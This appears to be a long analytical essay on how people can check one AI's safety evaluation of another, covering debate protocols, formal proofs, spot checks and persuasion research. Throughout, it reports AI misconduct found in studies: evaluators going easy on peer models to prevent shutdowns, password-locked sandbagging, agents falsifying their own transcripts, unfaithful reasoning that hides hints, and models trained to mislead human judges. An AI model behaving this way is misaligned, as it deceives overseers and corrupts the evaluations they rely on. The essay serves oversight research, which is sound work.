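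Critics doubt that such staged scenarios reveal much about ordinary use. Anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports that some told Axios the experiment's structure might have produced the result and the models might have known it was a simulation. Potter answered that her team had never claimed the models have a genuine motive to preserve their peers. This is a fair answer about motives, but it leaves open how often a real evaluator would do the same. In a real audit, A may have no history with B and no reason to think that its report will get B shut down. The study does show that an evaluator's leniency can depend on what it believes its report will lead to, so testers have a reason not to tell it the consequences.

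Peer-preservation undermines agreement even between evaluators from different developers, because models from every developer in the study showed some of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that A and D will both clear everything whenever a bad report would lead to a shutdown, and that they otherwise err independently. After two all-clears, the probability that B is dangerous is then 1.4%, which is higher than the 1.2% after one all-clear from an evaluator that nobody suspects. Two alarms still raise the probability to 77%.

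Loyalty to a particular model family is a separate possibility. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how much consideration five models showed for other models across seven settings. In one, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing time so another could finish its work. In another, it could comfort a subordinate agent that had received abusive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration overall. Anthropic makes that model, and all three researchers are connected with the company.

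Each model was told which model it was dealing with. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own families, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards another Grok. Averaged over the settings, the differences were up to 13 percentage points. When Opus 4.8 was dealing with another Claude, it admitted to a bias 10% of the time and denied one 3% of the time, and in most transcripts it didn't mention the other model's identity. Reading its reasoning would therefore usually have given no evidence for or against favouritism.

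Opus 4.8 can be kinder to other Claudes and still grade them fairly. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between this kind of regard and collusion in current models. Repeating Anthropic's label test on Opus 4.8 would be an easy way to check whether it grades other Claudes fairly.

Dietrich works on a system in which one model weighs the assessments of three others, and his proposed remedy is to delete everything that identifies those three. He hasn't tested whether this works. He thinks a model is unlikely to recognise another's style from 100 to 300 words written to a fixed role. An evaluator that reads thousands of pages of B's transcripts sees much more of B's style, so it might recognise B even with the name removed.

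### Asking a competitor

If the problem is that Claude models evaluate Claude, another company's model could evaluate it instead. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results.

In an exchange like this, the tester doesn't profit from the target's release, and any favouritism its evaluators have towards their own model family no longer helps the target. An all-clear from a competitor is therefore stronger evidence than one from the developer, though an alarm is weaker evidence. In a mutual exchange, each side might also go easy on the other in the hope of getting the same treatment, and readers would struggle to tell if they had.

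Using evaluators from different companies helps less with shared mistakes. On Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard, the agreement rate was about 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, so most of the excess agreement was also present between companies. Developers train on much of the same text, use similar methods and read each other's research, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators may well miss the same kinds of fault.

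The 2025 exchange also covered models that were already on the market, so no release decision depended on it. A similar exchange for B would require its developer to give a competitor access to an unreleased product and perhaps to its transcripts, which companies are reluctant to do. A competitor's evaluator might also be worse at drawing out B's faults because it had practiced on other models.

A company that wants a useful second opinion should care more about how much the second evaluator's errors differ from the first's than about how accurate it is. Suppose D is replaced by an evaluator with twice A's error rates, which misses 40% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, but whose errors are independent of A's. After two all-clears, the belief that the model is dangerous is 0.58%, compared with 0.73% with the more accurate but correlated D. After two alarms, it is 56% instead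 of 41%. The less accurate evaluator might be an AI that uses a different method, or a person. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wenger and Kenett that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

Differences between models are useful only if they are more than noise, and Goel and colleagues have some evidence that they often are. They trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two initially made different mistakes. The weaker models' answers evidently contained some information that the stronger models lacked.

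Developers can use the same planted faults to measure both A's reliability and the correlation between A's and D's errors. If they gave both evaluators 50 models with planted faults, A would miss about ten, and the developers would count how many of those ten D also missed. A count of about two would suggest that the evaluators err independently, and about six would suggest a correlation near 0.5. Ten models are enough only for a rough estimate, and the correlation might be different for natural faults.

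## Claims that can be checked without trusting the source

If A and D share a blind spot, asking both won't reveal it. The people deciding about B would be better off with a check that works even if A is biased, careless or lying. Mathematicians have the most reliable checks of this kind, but even those leave a lot for people to judge.

### Proofs that nobody can read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions never match. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to fewer than 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to deal with each one, which produced more work than any person could have checked by hand.

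The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof is something mathematicians can survey from beginning to end, and nobody had surveyed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them, Simon, whose results are so good that the others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to the computer had the same form. People have better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but those grounds come from experience with machines, so the theorem rests partly on an experiment.

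When one AI reports that another is dangerous, we currently have to take its word for it. Mathematicians have found a way to rely much less on trust. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and it doesn't depend on the author's honesty. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in another proof assistant, Coq, in 2005.

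Anyone who relies on such a proof still has to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect, and trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. When OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result was important. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. A reader who can run Lean hardly needs that promise, except about whether the formal statements are the right ones.

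### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

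One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years on proving the conjecture, and she thought the manuscript read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Tymoczko would have found this proof even harder to survey than Appel and Haken's. But people have much better reason to believe it than to believe an equally unreadable manuscript that Lean hasn't checked.

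Asking another AI to read the manuscript is no substitute for checking the proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and Sol called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Sol may be right, but to know that, a reader has to find out how well Sol judges proofs, which brings back the problems of relying on an evaluator.

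#### What the Lean proof is a proof of

Later checks of two of OpenAI's best-known results show how important it is that the formal version match the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differ. One lemma in OpenAI's paper states that controlling the result takes four extra derivatives of a function. The Lean proof uses five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version establishes a different bound by a different argument.

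In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 when x is 0, while the original expression gives 1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but neither fact showed whether the original argument was sound.

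Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem seems to hold, but mathematicians who want to build on the paper's lemmas still have to check them. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so an expert can still compare one statement with its formal version.

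In the other case, experts disagreed about whether the proved statement was the one the problem asks for. OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University raises an objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that doesn't depend on finding an error in the Lean proof. He argues that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties.

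### How a weak checker can catch a strong liar

Few danger claims can be written in Lean, but a checker can also learn a lot by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are different colours, his friend can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she can only guess, and if they repeat the test 20 times, her chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It works because the man knows whether he swapped the balls, even though he can't see the difference his friend claims to see.

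The people deciding about B could use the same method. If A says that B's failures look different from those of a model that is genuinely bad at hacking, they could show A unlabelled failed attempts by both models in random order and ask which model made each one. Twenty right answers in a row would be very strong evidence that A can tell them apart. But A might be recognising B's writing style rather than deliberate failure.

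Spot checks can also verify a long report without repeating all the work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about published papers that also works for test runs. Suppose A reports that B deliberately abandoned a working attack in 66 of 99 runs, and everyone agrees that B is sandbagging if it did so in at least 50. If B isn't sandbagging, at most 49 of the 66 can be genuine, so at least 17 must be false. A security expert who examined one of the 66 at random would then have about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If she examined ten, her chance of finding at least one would be about 96%.

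If A had reported exactly 50 runs, a single false one would overturn the conclusion, and the expert would have to examine all 50 to be sure. The method also assumes that she can tell from one run whether B gave up on purpose, and checking more runs won't help if she can't.

### Debate, and flaws that neither side can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI do the searching. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The first AI writes the change and the second looks for bugs. The second claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step in reply, and the second disputes one step, which calls a piece of outside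 software. Eventually they disagree only about which version of that software the company uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power can settle much harder problems in this way. Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, and that the judge gets the last small question right.

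Real debaters have limited computing power, and Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime when the number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that the number isn't prime, but those tests don't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't find out which, so it has to guess and will almost certainly lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose unintentionally in Barnes's experiments.

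Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this by changing what the opponent has to do. The "prover" divides its argument into sub-claims, and the "estimator" only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose there are ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was off by only ten percentage points and the prover earns a small reward. Because the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, it gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw in its argument that nobody can find.

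Even with this protection, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every sub-question itself and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. In the example with 66 runs, ρ is about 4. An honest estimator can also beat unstable or obfuscated arguments, but only on average over many questions. It also needs more computing power than the prover, by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each step. As in the original proposal, human judgement has to be right at the last step. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors later fixed it.

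Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that rejecting a true but unstable argument errs on the side of safety. That is true if the argument is that an AI is safe. If one AI has a correct but unstable argument that another is dangerous, rejecting it could lead to the dangerous AI's release.

Li and colleagues improve the guarantee by having the opponent either pick a sub-claim to dispute or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Honesty is then the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average. The drawback is that the chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of the argument. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, one debate catches a lie at least once in 4⁵, or 1,024, tries, so about 3,000 debates would be enough to be 95% sure of catching it. That is still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion final sub-claims in an argument with 99 branches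 at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses people only as a source of yes-or-no answers can do substantially better.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

In experiments, real judges fall short of the ones in these theorems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The people deciding about B are between these two cases, because they can't read thousands of pages of transcripts but can look up any page that a debater mentions.

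Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of discussion with AI advisers. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Carro and colleagues used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. They also used several AI models as judges.

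| Judge and topic | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 | one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

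Debate helped people in both studies, while a single adviser didn't. But each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing. Among people with sceptical views about COVID-19, debate's advantage over a single adviser was only 4.7 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over. Their best result came from groups of people with weighted votes, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

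Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles that a computer could mark. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they also heard from the critic than when they heard only from the proposer, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, scores changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance.

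In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judge also checked the proposed answer much less often when it had a critic's opinion to read. Elasky and colleagues say the judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of as a claim to verify. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the first criticism. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that if A and C debate whether B is dangerous, and C points to a run in which B seems to have made a beginner's mistake, a security expert should inspect that run instead of just asking which evaluator sounded more convincing.

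Developers can also use debate to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. It soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. When a critic was added, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for many more training steps. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%. But in preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate training will normally have this result unless developers restrict the debaters.

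### Demonstrable danger and undemonstrable safety

If A claims that B can break into a network, it can let others test the claim instead of debating it. A would have to hand over everything needed to repeat the attack, including the exact version of B, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. A security expert who gives A's word no weight could then build her own practice network, put a long random string on a protected machine, and see whether B brings it back. B can't guess the string, so if B returns it, B got in. The result doesn't depend on trusting A or on B being honest, because B can't get the string by pretending to break in.

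As with a Lean proof, people still have to decide whether the statement being checked is the one they care about. B may have broken into a practice network with no defenders, when the people deciding want to know whether it could break into a bank's network. A security expert can judge how closely the two networks resemble each other without knowing how A reached its conclusions.

A claim that B is safe can't be demonstrated this way. One successful break-in proves that B can break into a network. But the claim that B has no hidden tendency to sabotage covers every situation B could meet, so B might behave well in a million tests and still misbehave in the next situation. The same is true of claims that B can't do something or that its safeguards are adequate.

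The theory of debate measures this difference with ρ. Suppose someone defends an all-clear by dividing the situations into 99 kinds and claiming that B is safe in each. The conclusion fails if any of these claims is false, so ρ is 99, and debate saves no work over checking every kind. If A instead claims that B sabotages work in one kind of situation, ρ is 1, because there is only one claim to check. An opponent of the all-clear may also be convinced that there is a fault but unable to say where, like the debater facing the 600-digit number.

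Appel and Haken could prove a claim about infinitely many maps because maps obey exact rules, which let them reduce the problem to a finite list of cases. Nobody has comparable rules for what a large language model will do. Researchers would need far fewer separate checks if they could show from B's internal workings that it couldn't recognise an opportunity for sabotage, but they don't yet understand models well enough to do that.

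Testers can put a limit on how often B misbehaves in situations like the ones they tried. If they pick 3,000 situations at random from B's ordinary use and B behaves well in all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000. This is little evidence about rare situations, and none about situations that B would meet only after release. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, some models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so random testing would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who knew it could demonstrate the hidden ability in a minute.

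A distrusted evaluator can therefore prove some claims that a model is dangerous, but hardly any claims that one is safe. People should ask A for a demonstration whenever it says a model can do something harmful. If A had full access to B and months to work and still can't produce one, that is a reason to doubt its claim.

### Hard cases

#### An act that happens only once

Suppose B deletes some safety data in one run, and then behaves well when the developer repeats the run 1,000 times. The deletion still happened, and a reliable log proves it. B must not be able to alter that log, since agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own transcripts. The repeated runs help estimate how often B would delete the data again. If they matched the original conditions, the rate is probably below 0.3%. A company that ran B in similar conditions 100,000 times a day could still see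 up to 300 deletions a day, even though none occurred in the 1,000 repeats. B may also have behaved well because it recognized that the repeats were tests.

#### A demonstration that the evaluator helped to produce

A might get B to break into the network by telling it exactly which weakness to attack and which commands to use. The break-in would be real, but the skill might be A's. Similarly, when Astra quietly corrected the false proof about the polynomial, the argument that passed the check wasn't the user's. An expert can find out how much A contributed by removing its hints one at a time, or by giving the same instructions to a model that everyone agrees is bad at hacking. If that model also gets in, the attack is weak evidence of B's hacking ability.

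Extra training raises the same problem. If B succeeds only after A has trained it on examples of hacking, B may have been hiding the ability or may have learned it from the training. The developer could give a similar but weaker model the same training and compare how quickly the two improve.

Prompting matters even more for claims about what an AI tends to do. If A instructs B to sabotage a project and B does so, this shows that B obeys harmful instructions, not that it would sabotage a project without being told to. Some auditing tools even let the evaluator write the first words of the tested AI's reply. People can judge such a demonstration only if they have the whole transcript, clearly marked to show who wrote each part.

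#### An ability too dangerous to reproduce

If AI A says that AI B can design a more contagious virus, nobody should make the virus to find out. Testers could ask B to do similar work on a harmless organism, or ask it questions whose answers a few specialists know from unpublished experiments. Correct answers would show that B has some of the necessary knowledge, and nobody would have to publish a recipe. This is similar to a well-known example of a zero-knowledge proof, in which a colour-blind man learns that two balls differ in colour without learning which one is red.

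Both methods test a substitute for the real ability. B might know the answers and still be unable to guide someone through the laboratory work. Most people would also have to take the specialists' word for the results, but they would at least be trusting people instead of A, and a second group of specialists could repeat the test.

### What a program can check in a report

Most of A's report will be statements about what the transcripts contain, and an ordinary program can check some of these without any AI. It can confirm that each quotation appears at the cited place in the transcript and that B, not the user, wrote it. It can also confirm that a command ran at the stated time, that a cited document exists, and that the totals in a table match the records. To detect tampering, the developer can compute a short code called a hash from each log as soon as a run ends. Even a tiny change to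 the log would give a different hash. These checks take so little computation that they can be applied to every line of a report. The program also doesn't interpret the evidence, so it can't share A's interpretation, as a second AI might.

But a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since the developer computed the hash. If the log was incomplete or false to begin with, the hash will still match. A genuine quotation can also mislead when its context is left out. If B wrote "I should fail this one" about a practice exercise in which the user had asked for a wrong answer, A could quote those words accurately and still give the wrong impression.

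A program also can't detect what A left out. Sol's misleading account of the malicious pull request at Hugging Face might have passed all of these checks. A program could confirm that A opened all the transcripts, but not that A noticed everything important in them.

Suppose A reports that, in run 212, B wrote that a successful attack "would cause problems for the release" just before abandoning its attack. A program can confirm that B wrote those words and where they appear in the run. A security expert can continue the attack from where B stopped to see whether it would have worked. Neither check shows whether B stopped to avoid a high score or because it thought an attack would be harmful, which matters for deciding whether B is sandbagging. To judge B's motive, people have to interpret the passage in context, and they will probably start from A's explanation of it.

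## Explanations that convince without being checked

If A clearly explains why B abandoned its attack in run 212, the people deciding about B may feel they have checked the claim when they have only followed the explanation. An explanation can be good in four ways that are easy to confuse. It is true if what it claims about B is correct, and faithful if it correctly describes how A reached its conclusion. It is understandable if readers can follow it, and convincing if they believe it.

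An explanation can be faithful, easy to understand or convincing without being true. Suppose A counted every run that ended early as a deliberate failure by B, and says so in its report. The explanation is faithful, but it is false if the test software cut those runs off after an hour. "B can't hack, because its developer removed all the hacking material from its training data" is easy to understand, but it is false if B learned to hack from ordinary programming manuals. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a convincing falsehood. A model chose the wrong answer to a question about open-access journals and supported it with invented economic statistics. The person judging the answer agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

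### How often models disclose what influenced them

Readers can seldom tell whether an explanation is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors led to the decision. It needn't mention every calculation inside the model. They also want the reasoning to be logically sound, but accept that this can't be a strict requirement, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

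Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model did addition, while another part worked more like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method works and is easy to follow, but the description left out the lookup table. In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the researchers found from its internal activity that it had worked backwards from the hint.

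In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention, in their written reasoning, the hints they use. They gave models exam questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

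Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. An evaluator can easily encounter that second kind of hint, as Claude did when it found its own earlier review of a system card and largely repeated it.

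These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. A second way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Barez and colleagues also relay a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. So nobody can say what rate would apply to A, but every model in both studies sometimes failed to mention an influence that had changed its answer.

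The models acknowledged the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they know, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only A's one-page report would probably miss such an admission.

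*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasons on standard test questions, where nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell which steps of the written reasoning mattered. They cut off small models' solutions to maths problems after each step and had the model finish the solution 50 times. In one solution, two steps in which the model noted a possible mistake were worded almost alike. The first had no effect on the model's final answer, while the second raised the chance of its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Other models that tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but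 fell well short of what was possible. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) mentions a related finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that a detector examining a model's internal state before it had written anything could predict, as well as an AI monitor that read all the reasoning, whether the model would use a hint.

All this affects how much the people deciding can learn from B's written reasoning, as well as from A's. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that B is sandbagging, then search its transcripts and find no plan to fail. If sandbagging models wrote down such a plan 70% of the time and honest models never did, the chance would fall to about 11%. If sandbagging models did so only 25% of the time, it would fall only to about 24%. In both cases, finding a plan would be strong evidence of sandbagging.

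Many researchers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the subject, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, made claims that depend on the reasoning being faithful. The estimate itself relies on an AI's judgment, since GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts and people didn't check most of them.

The people deciding about B can run a hint test on A by giving it B's transcripts many times, with a note in half the copies saying that the developer expects an all-clear. If A clears B more often with the note but never mentions the note, its explanations leave out something that influenced its verdict.

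### What convinces people

Developers often train models with rewards that imitate human approval, so a model can increase its reward by being right or by only seeming right. Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. Each group judged answers to 250 questions, produced before and after the training.

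| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitating judges of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, imitating general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more accurate. The judges hadn't become careless either, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often. Their models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about A. But nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, and a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model with planted flaws did little better than guessing on these.

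More recent models can out-argue experts when asked to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

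The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were inaccurate, people were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation of 0.05).

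Policy opinions can't be scored as true or false, so these experiments don't show how often people came to believe something false. A's instructions also presumably don't tell it to persuade anyone. Still, a page with 37 specifics about B may persuade readers mainly because there are so many, and limiting its length might help. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the company would have decided whether to release B long before then.

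Showing a model's reasoning might make people more deferential, though the evidence is thin. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step text resembles a person thinking, so readers come to see the model as something they could defer to. Whether they do defer depends on whether they also think it knows more than they do. The argument is conceptual, without an experiment, and Lack and colleagues say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They would still discourage people from asking models for their reasons. That would be a mistake with A, because without its reasons the security expert wouldn't know what to check.

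People can also misjudge human experts whose mistakes an AI corrects. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student planning courses with an adviser. For some, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid choice, which either the adviser or an AI later caught, so everyone ended up with a valid timetable. The mistake lowered average trust in the adviser from 85 to 64 out of 100 when no AI was involved, and from 83 to 67 when the adviser used an AI to check the plan. Catching the mistake didn't significantly raise trust in the AI, even though the AI was never wrong. So if A publicly corrected the company's security expert, her colleagues might trust her less than an expert whose mistakes nobody caught, without trusting A any more.

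### When a source could convince you either way

*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many versions of a message and send the most persuasive one. If AI systems become much better at persuading people than people are at judging them, there is a simple argument for giving little weight to how convincing their explanations are:

1. Being convinced by an explanation is evidence for its conclusion only if you would have been less likely to be convinced had the conclusion been false.
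2. A source that is much better at persuading than you are at judging could convince you either way.
3. So being convinced by such a source is little evidence that it is right.

Suppose a human expert convinces her listeners 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. Being convinced by her is then evidence for her claim with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which would raise a listener's confidence in it from 30% to 53%. If a better persuader convinces people 98% of the time when it is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is 1.03 and confidence rises only from 30% to 31%.

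People should still take A's alarm into account. It raised their belief from 5% to 30% because of A's results in a trial, and those results don't depend on how well A writes. But people shouldn't go from 30% to 60% just because the accompanying page is persuasive. They could guard against this by agreeing, before anyone reads the explanation, how much an alarm will change their minds. The superior persuader fails to convince them 2% of the time when it is right and 5% when it is wrong, so a failure would lower a 30% belief to about 15%.

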